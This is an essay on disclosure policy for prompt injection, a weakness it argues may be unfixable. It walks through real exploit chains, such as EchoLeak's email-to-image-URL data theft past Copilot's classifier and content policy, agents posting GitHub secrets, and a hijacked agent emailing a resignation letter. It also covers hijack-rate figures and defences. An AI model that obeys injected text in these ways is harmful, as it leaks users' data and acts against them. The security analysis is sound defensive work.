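# Whether to Publish New Exploits of Prompt Injection and Other Unfixable Vulnerability Classes

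## What is decided when a flaw cannot be patched?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a security flaw in software. The finder must choose whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when. By custom, the finder tells the software's vendor first and publishes once a fix exists. This custom suits prompt injection, a weakness of products built on large language models, poorly because at least one leading vendor doubts that anyone will ever fix it completely. Researchers keep finding new ways to exploit it.

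A prompt injection is text that an AI system reads as material to process but obeys as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, an email or a file, in which case the attacker needs no access to the system at all. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may do so. (In a jailbreak, by contrast, it is the user who supplies the input, to get what the developer trained the model to refuse.)

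### One stream of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the system has fetched enter the model as one sequence. The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one, appends it and repeats. As David C puts it, there is only ever the "next token"; no step in this loop runs commands or merely stores content.

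*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) traces where a model loses the distinction between instructions and data. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers taken from a table. The word "you" gets the same vector in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email, and the vector carries no tag for its origin. Later layers then compute each new internal state as a weighted sum over the earlier ones, so the email contributes to the state from which the model computes whether to call a tool or refuse a request. Giving the email zero weight would keep the model safe from it, but the model could then no longer summarise it.

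Developers mark the boundary with delimiters or with labels for who is speaking, and models learn to use these markers to some extent. But an attacker can often type the delimiter too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. Pant and colleagues also looked for the boundary inside one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by measuring the distance between its internal states for system prompts and those for user messages. The distance rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 by the last layer. This is loose evidence, since system prompts differ from chat messages in subject as well as in source, but it is consistent with a model that partly learns the distinction and does not retain it.

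Security people often compare prompt injection to SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and a carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a query, so a visitor can type SQL and have the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the command with placeholders and passes the visitor's text separately as values for them, and the database engine never interprets those values as instructions, whatever they contain. The fix is exact because the database engine works from a formal definition of a command, which a language model lacks.

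Even the exact repair spread slowly. According to David C, the attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and websites became safe only after a decade of breaches. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims.

### What the NCSC and OpenAI have said

David C of the NCSC wrote that it is "very possible that prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and in his summary that there is "a good chance" of this. People often overstate this by citing the NCSC as having declared prompt injection unfixable. In one place he argues more bluntly that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies whose risk "can't be mitigated". (A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges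 on his behalf.) He marks that as his own argument, though, and the advice he draws from it is to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to keep language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

OpenAI took a similar position two weeks later in a post about the agent in its Atlas browser, which reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It adds that the nature of the problem makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". Most of the post is about the progress OpenAI expects to keep making.

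The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams because a scam exploits a person's inattention or trust, whereas prompt injection stems from the model's architecture. That seems right about the cause, but the comparison is more useful as a guide to defence. OpenAI used it that way in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do, much as a firm caps the refunds a customer-service clerk may grant.

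David C of the NCSC describes a mechanism and bases a forecast on it, while OpenAI states only an expectation, and neither offers a proof. OpenAI's admission carries some weight because a vendor has commercial reasons to play down such a problem, although a vendor may also benefit if its customers come to accept the problem as unavoidable, like spam.

### Class, flaw, chain and payload

These forecasts concern a vulnerability class, a kind of weakness that many systems share. A researcher's new finding is narrower. One attack that OpenAI describes, which its own automated attacker found, can be divided into four levels. The class is prompt injection. The flaw was that the Atlas agent, at the time, treated text in a received email as authoritative. The exploit chain is the sequence of steps that leads to the damage. In this case, the email arrives in the inbox, and the user later asks the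 agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent opens the email while doing this, follows its instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The payload is the exact wording of the email.

The four last for different lengths of time. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and shipped it to all Atlas users. An update like that can make a payload useless overnight and may break a chain. Some links of a chain can also be fixed permanently, even while the vulnerability class remains unfixed.

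The four also differ in how secret they are. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, ranks the weakness first on its list of risks to language-model applications. Nobody can place the class under embargo any more, but a finder can still publish or hold back a chain, a payload, or the news that a particular product is vulnerable to them.

### Three things "unfixable" can mean

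"Unfixable" can mean that no fix is possible in principle, that nobody knows of one, or that the available fix would reduce the system's usefulness too much. Writers on prompt injection switch between these meanings, and the evidence for each differs a good deal.

Two recent papers argue for impossibility in principle. Pant and colleagues ask that a model's privileged decisions (refusing, calling a tool, writing to memory) depend only on what an untrusted text means and never on how someone has encoded it. They then consider the best possible guess at whether a given internal representation came from a trusted or an untrusted source. With both sources equally likely, its error rate is

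$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. Training cannot make up for it with certainty, because it covers finitely many phrasings of a message and an attacker has endlessly many to choose from.

Training alone therefore cannot guarantee safety. The last step of the proof moves from "cannot guarantee" to "fails", which does not follow, because a model might happen to behave correctly on phrasings it never saw. Published attacks show that real models often do not, but this is an observation rather than a theorem. The result covers the architecture in common use today, but the paper exempts whole families of design, including models that process trusted and untrusted text through separate encoders and systems in which a program outside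 the model authorises every action.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Give each prompt $x$ a danger score $f(x)$ and call it safe when $f(x) < \tau$. Suppose that the filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. It must then also leave prompts on the edge of the safe region unchanged, so some prompt with a score of exactly $\tau$ passes through, and the filter fails to make every prompt safe. The proof has been checked by computer, but its assumptions are restrictive. A prompt exactly at the threshold is a mild failure, and the stronger result, that a whole region of unsafe prompts survives the filter, requires the danger score to rise steeply enough near that edge. The theorem does not cover retraining, new architectures,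 hard blocklists or filters that sometimes reject harmless prompts.

The claim that nobody knows of a fix is better supported, though one good paper could make it outdated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating instructions from data, "if attainable", as an open research problem. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel says that no mechanism yet reliably enforces a privilege boundary between system prompts, user queries and retrieved content.

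A defense against prompt injection can also block legitimate requests. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the agent cannot check the approval, the email looks the same whether the approval is real or forged, so any policy must act on it with the same probability $p$ in both cases. The attack then succeeds with probability $p$, and the honest request fails with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to one, so a defender can reduce one only by increasing the other. Better verification, such as a cryptographic signature or a question to the user, makes such cases rarer, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not show that such a case will always exist.

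OpenAI already offers a version of this tradeoff. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that turns off tools an attacker could use to extract data and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. OpenAI says most users do not need it. The setting does not fix the underlying weakness. Injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers, according to OpenAI's help page (quoted in Willison, 2026).

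Whether a general fix is impossible or merely decades off makes little difference to someone deciding what to do with an exploit this month, because an embargo lasts only weeks or months. The third meaning is different in practice, because a deployer (the organisation or person who decides what data and actions the product can reach) could accept the drawbacks of a fix today if the danger seemed to warrant it.

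### What an embargo is for

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing after a fix or an agreed date. The period of secrecy before publication is called the embargo. Much of the written guidance comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures for decades. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) sets out its approach at length. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* places every disclosure between telling everyone everything immediately and never telling anyone anything, and cites earlier research at Carnegie Mellon that found neither extreme to be best for society.

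The case for waiting is that some attackers do not yet know of the flaw, and publication would inform them while users have no defence. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy is available. Secrecy is tolerable because it is temporary. The vendor is preparing a patch, and once users have installed it, the exposure ends and the details can be published with little harm.

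Suppose that publishing an exploit causes $u$ successful attacks a day beyond what attackers would have managed anyway (the attacker uplift), until a patch reaches users on day $T$. Publishing on an earlier day $t$ then causes $u(T-t)$ extra attacks, a number that falls to zero as $t$ approaches $T$. Without a patch, there is no $T$, and so no date on which publication becomes harmless. Delay still postpones the extra attacks, but users may be as exposed when the embargo ends as when it began.

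For a class of flaws that cannot be patched, no one can promise that a remedy will end the exposure, but that promise fails only sometimes for an individual finding. CERT/CC asks for a remediation plan that is "ideally a software patch" but may use other mechanisms, and a vendor that can retrain a model or close one link of a chain still has a remedy to offer.

The existing rules for ending an embargo only partly cover flaws that cannot be patched. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats an embargo as a courtesy to the vendor. Under its guidance, the embargo becomes moot once attackers use the flaw or the details leak, and the reporter is released from any implied obligation when the vendor declines to act. The guide has no entry for a vendor who accepts the report, ships a partial mitigation and says the rest will stay open indefinitely.

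People who favour publishing exploits quickly argue that there is no patch to wait for, and that secrecy mostly keeps deployers ignorant of a risk that only they can limit. People who favour restraint argue that without a patch, an exploit may stay useful to attackers for years, so the finder should delay publishing it, leave out the working parts, or withhold it entirely.

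## Which parts of a prompt injection exploit can be fixed?

A typical prompt injection exploit needs four links. Hostile text has to reach the model (entry), the model has to obey it (obedience), the product has to have access to private data or tools worth misusing (access), and there has to be a route by which the data leaves or the action takes effect (exit). When the NCSC and OpenAI doubt that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed, they are talking about obedience. The other links are largely ordinary software and settings, which can be changed.

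### Who can close each link

Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. A vendor's main defence at the point where outside text enters the system is a probabilistic classifier that scans that text. Microsoft trains its own classifier on known injection techniques and keeps updating it. A deployer can also block all outside material from reaching the assistant, but then the assistant cannot do tasks that require such material, such as summarising a customer's complaint.

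Whoever trains the model or writes its system prompt is responsible for making it less likely to obey injected instructions. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique marks untrusted text by putting random delimiters around it, inserting a special character between its words, or encoding all of it. The system prompt then tells the model to ignore any instructions in the marked text. The three versions differ in how much they protect and how much they interfere with the model's work on the text. Microsoft classifies Spotlighting as a probabilistic defense.

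The deployer largely controls what the assistant can access. Injected text can use only the assistant's permissions, which are usually the user's own. An organisation can label its sensitive files and bar Microsoft 365 Copilot from summarising them. This control is deterministic, but it makes Copilot useless for those files, which may be the ones employees most want help with. Microsoft advises organisations to expect some attacks to succeed and to give agents few privileges, for short periods.

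The vendor usually controls the channel through which stolen data leaves. If an assistant's answer contains an image, the user's browser requests the image automatically, and the requested address can carry stolen data to the attacker's server. The vendor can refuse to display outside images and links. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon fixed a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer rendering links, which removed the harmless ones too. Sometimes only the vendor can see the data leaving. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a victim's browser and workplace monitoring might record nothing during ShadowLeak, an exploit of ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, because it sent data out from the provider's side. The people who found ShadowLeak reported it in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

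Even a deterministic exit control can have a flaw. Anthropic let Claude's page-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so injected text could not get Claude to open a made-up address containing stolen data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer through the sequence of links it followed. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following such links, even though following links is a normal part of browsing.

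Vendors can also make the user approve each risky action, but this is less safe than it sounds. In a study that Anthropic published and Willison summarises, 1,053 paid developers each worked through a session in which one permission request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic checker, which it said would have blocked 89% of those commands, so it had a reason to favour a low refusal rate. But the true rate would have to be several times higher for routine approval to count as closing a link.

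### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an exploit chain against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions, and puts the most sensitive material it can find in the URL of an image. The browser then requests the image, which sends the data to the attacker without anyone clicking anything.

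Ravia (2025), whose team at the startup Aim Security found the exploit chain, describes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how it passed each guardrail. A classifier for injected prompts let the email through because it read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed a less common way of writing them. The last guardrail was the page's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, and this service relayed the data. The attacker needed no trick to gain access to the data, since Copilot could already read the employee's material.

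Aim found the chain in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May, and that Aim withheld its research until the fix was complete. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix to May. Aim published on 11 June. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was on the very high side, and that the fix took this long partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

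Coordinated disclosure worked as intended in this case. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, lists no known exploitation and describes the product as an exclusively hosted service. Microsoft could therefore repair Copilot on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. The finder did not have to worry, as with ordinary software, about the weeks between a patch's release and its installation.

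Microsoft has said less about what it changed. The vulnerability record does not describe the fix, and Microsoft's statement to Goldman mentions only updated products and added "defense-in-depth measures". Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public material, write that Copilot began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Microsoft's own post of July 2025, which does not name EchoLeak, describes deterministic blocks on data theft through images and certain untrusted links. All of these changes restrict what goes into the model or what comes out. The model still reads strangers' emails and company files as one sequence of text, which Gruss called the basic design flaw.

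Reddy and Gujral also judged which of eight possible defences would have stopped the theft. They concluded that controls on outgoing requests (address lists, a strict content security policy, a proxy that loads only signed images) would have stopped it, as would human review of outside content, but that tagging untrusted text in the prompt would not. They ran no experiments, and their table seems to conflict with their text. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses outside email to answer questions about internal projects, but in the table they mark a default of internal sources only as failing to stop the theft.

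Aim's publications give conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak*, Aim Security's question-and-answer page, says Copilot's default configuration was at fault and that organisations can restrict data with labels or configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting worked, the embargo that kept the exploit from attackers also kept a usable defence from customers for about four months. Nobody seems to have exploited EchoLeak in that time, so the embargo probably did little harm, but the finders could not have known that in January.

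No later report describes the EchoLeak chain working again after Microsoft fixed it, but the general pattern came back within a year. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a Copilot chain that starts with one click on a genuine Microsoft link containing hidden instructions. Copilot's answer includes an image, which the browser requests before a safety filter has processed the answer. The request goes to Bing, which the content security policy allows, and Bing fetches the attacker's address. EchoLeak had used Teams for this step. Microsoft fixed this chain too. Willison records similar leaks in other companies' products. The email assistant Superhuman leaked data through Google Forms, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork leaked data through Anthropic's own file service, because both services were on lists of trusted domains.

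The fixes are still useful. A trusted service that forwards data to strangers is a conventional software flaw, and Varonis recommends that security teams search their lists of trusted services for any that do this. But because prompt injection itself remains unfixed, attackers have a reason to keep looking for another such service.

### What counts as the bug

Joseph Thacker, who hunts for security flaws in return for bounties, made a general argument out of this pattern. Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, claims that around 95% of the time the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection. He imagines an assistant that reads a user's email and gives it three bugs. It may leak a summary by displaying an image, by sending an email or by opening a web page. The injected text is nearly the same in each case, but the repairs differ: a restriction on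 images, the user's approval before anything goes out, and a rule that the assistant may open only addresses the user supplied. He complains that companies reject such reports as duplicates because they all have "prompt injection" in the title. (The 95% is an estimate from experience, and he does not present it as a measurement.)

His friend Daniel Miessler disagrees. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025), he compares the model to a pope who has to walk among crowds. Being close to thousands of strangers makes the pope vulnerable, even if the job requires it and everyone has accepted the risk. Miessler also points out that security people already call SQL injection, which stems from the same confusion of commands with data, a vulnerability. He worries mostly that without the label, engineers will treat the confusion as a fact of life and stop looking for designs that avoid it.

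Miessler seems right that an accepted weakness is still a weakness, and the series of Copilot exploit chains supports him. But Thacker's description is more useful to a finder deciding what to do with a particular exploit, because it identifies something a vendor can fix by a given date. Miessler more or less concedes this in a note saying that a bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact. Microsoft similarly treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact.

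Thacker allows for exceptions in which the injection itself is the vulnerability. Suppose a company uses a model to read its security logs and raise alerts. An attacker who gets text into the logs can tell the model to ignore a real intrusion. The wrong answer is itself the harm, so the attacker doesn't need the model to send data out or run a tool. A human could check every log entry, but then the company would not need the model. For such cases, Thacker offers only better training, better filters and acceptance of the risk.

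Vendors' policies are unsettled too. *"Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features"* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) studied 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Harms to ordinary security goals, such as unauthorised access to data, were in scope 91% of the time, prompt injection 71% and jailbreaking 27%. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks, so the prompt injection figure can describe only a minority of the industry. Still, the figures suggest that vendors are more likely to accept a report showing unauthorised access to data than one showing only that a model followed injected instructions.

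### How far defences lower the success rate

If the only part of the exploit left to address is the model's obedience to injected instructions, the vendor can lower the attack's success rate. How much lower depends heavily on the attacker. A defence may stop every attack on a fixed list and still fail against an adaptive attacker, who watches how it responds and tries again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

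Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. VentureBeat and ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Browser Agent Faces 31.5% Hijack Rate Pre-Safeguards* report the figures for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), and a separate VentureBeat article covers Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The figures for Opus 4.5 come directly from Anthropic. "Safeguards" are protections Anthropic adds around the model.

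| Model and setting | Attacker | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | Professional red-teamers, 129 web environments | Attacks | 31.5% | About 1% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool | Single attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Repeated attack | Breaches by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
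| Opus 4.5, browser | Anthropic's adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% |

The figure of about 1% deserves less trust than the others because it comes from ThreatCluster, a news aggregator. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.5 in the browser rows, but it may not have been weaker, because Anthropic had replaced an automated attacker with professionals.

Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time, and attackers had broken through in 78.6% of tests by the two-hundredth attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, they would have reached 86% by the tenth, so some tests must have been far harder than others. Being able to send many emails therefore makes an attacker much more dangerous, but less so than if all tests were equally hard.

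The same model did much better in other settings. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. It also ran an email assistant that Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to attack, and Willison reports that about 6,000 attempts failed to extract its secret. An exploit's success rate depends on the model, the setting and the attacker, so a finder cannot assume that a rate measured on one product applies to another.

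Later results are better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Willison, all 720 attempts across 72 scenarios failed against three recent models running with the automatic checker.

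These are real gains, and models are no longer helpless against injection. But zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, even if the attempts were independent and future attackers resemble the testers, which they may not. Within weeks Johann Rehberger, who specialises in these attacks, reported a method that he says beats the checker about 80% of the time. The agent downloads an archive and runs innocent-looking code that loads a malicious file from it. A reader pointed out to Willison that the model never obeys a hostile instruction in this attack, so it is strictly speaking a different weakness. Rehberger recommends running the agent in an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords within reach. This restricts what the agent can reach and what it can send out, without relying on the model's judgement.

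Some designs aim for a guarantee by keeping untrusted text from controlling what the system does. Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, an established technique in which software tracks where data came from and restricts what it may influence. Microsoft says FIDES deterministically prevents indirect injection in agents. A consortium that includes Microsoft has also published design patterns that give deterministic protection "in specific scenarios". That limit matters because an agent that has to act on an email's contents still faces the tradeoff between forged and honest requests that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

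### What an embargo can wait for

Let $u$ again be the number of extra attacks a day that publication causes. Suppose the vendor's mitigation cuts the exploit's success rate to a fraction $r$ of its previous value, and attackers try as often as before. A day of secrecy after the mitigation then prevents only about $ru$ attacks. If the vendor has permanently closed a link, $r$ is zero and the embargo is no longer needed. The browser figures for Opus 4.8 imply an $r$ of about 0.03, which is nearly as good. For 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, $r$ is about 0.73, so most of the danger remains with the safeguards in place. These figures are averages over many attacks. Training against one reported payload may greatly reduce that payload's success rate but barely reduce the success rate of a reworded version.

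An embargo is therefore most useful when the exploit depends on a permission or a route for sending data out that the vendor controls, especially in a hosted product. This was true of EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the hole in Claude's page-fetching tool, and the vendor could make a specific change in each case. The finder can rerun the exploit chain to check such a change before publishing.

A vendor can also respond to a new wording that gets past a classifier or a model, but the response only lowers the attack's success rate. The finder needs to know how much lower, against what attacker and after how many attempts. If the effective remedy is a setting that only deployers can change, waiting for the vendor helps only if the vendor intends to change the default or warn its customers.

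Embargoes help least when the harm lies in the product's normal output. Thacker's log reader is one example. Another is a self-copying attack on Copilot for Word that Håkon Måløy published in July 2026. Hidden instructions in a source document make Copilot alter the document a user is drafting and copy the instructions into it, so the new document can infect others. Microsoft had 144 days' notice, and Willison writes that there was still no mitigation for the full class of attack. People use Copilot for Word to carry material from old documents into new ones, and the attack spreads the same way, though Microsoft may still find better filters for hidden text.

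## Does publication help those who deploy AI agents?

The main argument for publishing at once is that deployers who know about an attack can limit its damage even when the vendor cannot remove the weakness. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, made this argument in an April 2025 post on his site, mbgsec, titled *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*.

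Bargury objects to sending every working injection privately to the vendor. The vendor blocks that prompt and calls the problem fixed, but someone finds another that works, often the same day. Users believe they are safer when they are not. In his view, an injection demonstrates a design choice, because an attacker who takes control of an agent can make it do anything it could do for its user. A vendor that builds a more powerful agent accepts more of this risk on its customers' behalf. Bargury argues that organisations cannot judge the risk without "visceral examples of what could go wrong", and that vendors will not hold back powerful features unless the public is watching.

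He would therefore treat injections like malware. Any general-purpose computer will run harmful programs, so nobody reports each new virus to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. Defenders instead share what they find as quickly as possible through services such as VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files.

The post is more moderate than its title, because Bargury still allows for private disclosure when a vendor has unknowingly made a risky choice. He says such reports should concern the agent's architecture rather than a specific prompt. This exception is broad. EchoLeak exploited an unwitting choice of this kind when it sent stolen data through a Microsoft Teams service, and some of Zenity's own findings seem to qualify too. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, the firm showed exploit chains against ChatGPT, Cursor, Salesforce Einstein and other products.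 In the Salesforce chain, planted customer records made the agent replace customers' email addresses with addresses at an attacker-controlled domain. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, Salesforce fixed the flaw on 11 July, before the talk.

### Where the malware comparison fails

Bargury writes that defenders publicly share malware, "or rather its hash", which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Defenders can use the hash to recognise the file, but nobody can rebuild the file from it. Publishing the text of a prompt, by contrast, gives every reader a working copy. Publishing only the prompt's hash would be safe but nearly useless, because an attacker could change one character to get a different hash, and the prompt would probably still work.

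One of Bargury's own arguments implies that publishing another working prompt does little for defenders. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, promised that the company would quickly detect and block attack campaigns against its Atlas browser. Bargury's reply, mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), calls blocking yet another prompt a PR strategy. He writes that researchers now generate working prompts automatically and never run out, so lists of bad prompts will fail just as antivirus software did. His argument supports publishing a demonstration of what an attacker can make an agent do, which need not include the exact prompt.

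Another difference is that defenders usually find malware samples in real attacks, so at least one attacker already has them. A researcher who builds a new exploit chain may be the only person who knows it. Sharing malware is therefore much more like sharing an injection found in a real attack than like sharing one built in a laboratory.

A later case partly supports his claim about false assurance. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that work inside GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. The attacker puts instructions in a comment or in the title of a proposed change. The agent reads them, runs commands and posts the project's secret keys where the attacker can see them. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports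 that Google responded by adding warnings to its system prompt, while Anthropic blocked one command. Guan says that Google's agent kept the same tools and that the attack on Anthropic's would still work in principle with a new payload, though he did not attempt a full bypass after Anthropic's fix. If a vendor has blocked only one wording of an attack, calling the flaw fixed misleads users. Other fixes have permanently blocked a step in an attack, as when Anthropic stopped Claude's page-fetching tool from following links on fetched pages.

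### How prompt injection became public

Another argument for publishing is that prompt injection is already public knowledge. It was secret for about four months in 2022, after Jon Cefalu of the company Preamble found that text supplied as input could override the instructions given to GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates his report to OpenAI to 3 May. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, the weakness had no quick, easy fix and was still there months later, when other researchers found it.

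The attack became public in stages in September 2022. On 5 September Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) announced a major security vulnerability in GPT-3 in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, though their abstract is mostly about inputs that make a model misclassify text. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, obeyed the sentence instead. The next day Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointing out that developers were building products by pasting users' text straight into their own instructions, and compared this to SQL injection. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an account for the security firm NCC Group, also puts Cefalu's private report before Goodside's publication. Preamble released its report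 on 22 September. Cefalu explained in a comment on Bruce Schneier's security blog that the issue was in the news and that people had already used the attack in the wild.

The embargo lasted 131 days, from Cefalu's report to Goodside's posts, and ended because Goodside had found the same weakness. Developers spent that time building on GPT-3 without knowing about it. The direct harm was probably small, since the attacks Willison could show mostly leaked instructions or produced ridiculous output. The delay may have done more harm to research. In September 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent of SQL's parameterised queries, but by April 2023 he thought one would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on existing models. Earlier publication would have started the search for one sooner, though it is hard to say whether four months would have mattered.

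Publication did not protect everyone. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers hijacked it immediately, and one got it to say that "we will overthrow the president" if he did not support remote work. The startup either had not heard the warning or released the bot despite it.

### What a new chain adds

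It has been public knowledge since September 2022 that a model may obey text it was only supposed to process. A newly published exploit chain can also identify an exposed product, how hostile text gets in, which permission makes the attack worthwhile and how data gets out. It also shows that the vendor's defences failed to stop the attack at the time.

If publishing an exploit chain helps deployers, it must add to public knowledge, which weakens the argument that publication is harmless because everyone already knows about the vulnerability class. Supporters of publication therefore have to show that the chain is useful to deployers without being equally useful to attackers. This is possible because deployers mostly need to know the permission and routes involved, while attackers also need a working payload. How well a finder can separate this information from the payload bears on how much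 to publish.

Thacker complains that treating prompt injection as a stand-alone vulnerability leads developers to prioritise the wrong fixes, and the same could happen to deployers. A company that reads "prompt injection found in a coding agent" has reason to worry but doesn't learn what to change. Guan explains, much more usefully, that the agents held secret keys and could run commands in the same environment where they read strangers' text. A company can check its own systems for that combination, and Guan expects the pattern to apply to Slack bots, email agents and software that deploys code.

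Users had little chance to learn any of this from the vendors. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Guan told Anthropic about the flaw in October 2025. In November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, paid him $100 and updated a section of its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500 in March, and Google also paid a bounty. None of the three published an advisory or obtained a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many teams keep their agents at a fixed version. Security scanners rely on CVEs to flag vulnerable software, so these teams could keep running the vulnerable version without any alert. Guan published his account of the shared pattern in April 2026.

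Unlike Copilot, these GitHub agents are software that deployers install and configure themselves. A fix does not protect deployers until they adopt it, so withholding the exploit after the fix is available leaves them exposed for no obvious benefit.

### What deployers can do, and what only the vendor can

The most useful thing a deployer can do in response to a report is remove a permission. In Guan's case, that means keeping keys and powerful commands away from any agent that reads outsiders' comments. If the agent needs the permission, the deployer can instead restrict outgoing connections so that a hijacked agent can't send out what it finds. Neither measure depends on recognising the hostile text, so both also work against attacks that nobody has written yet.

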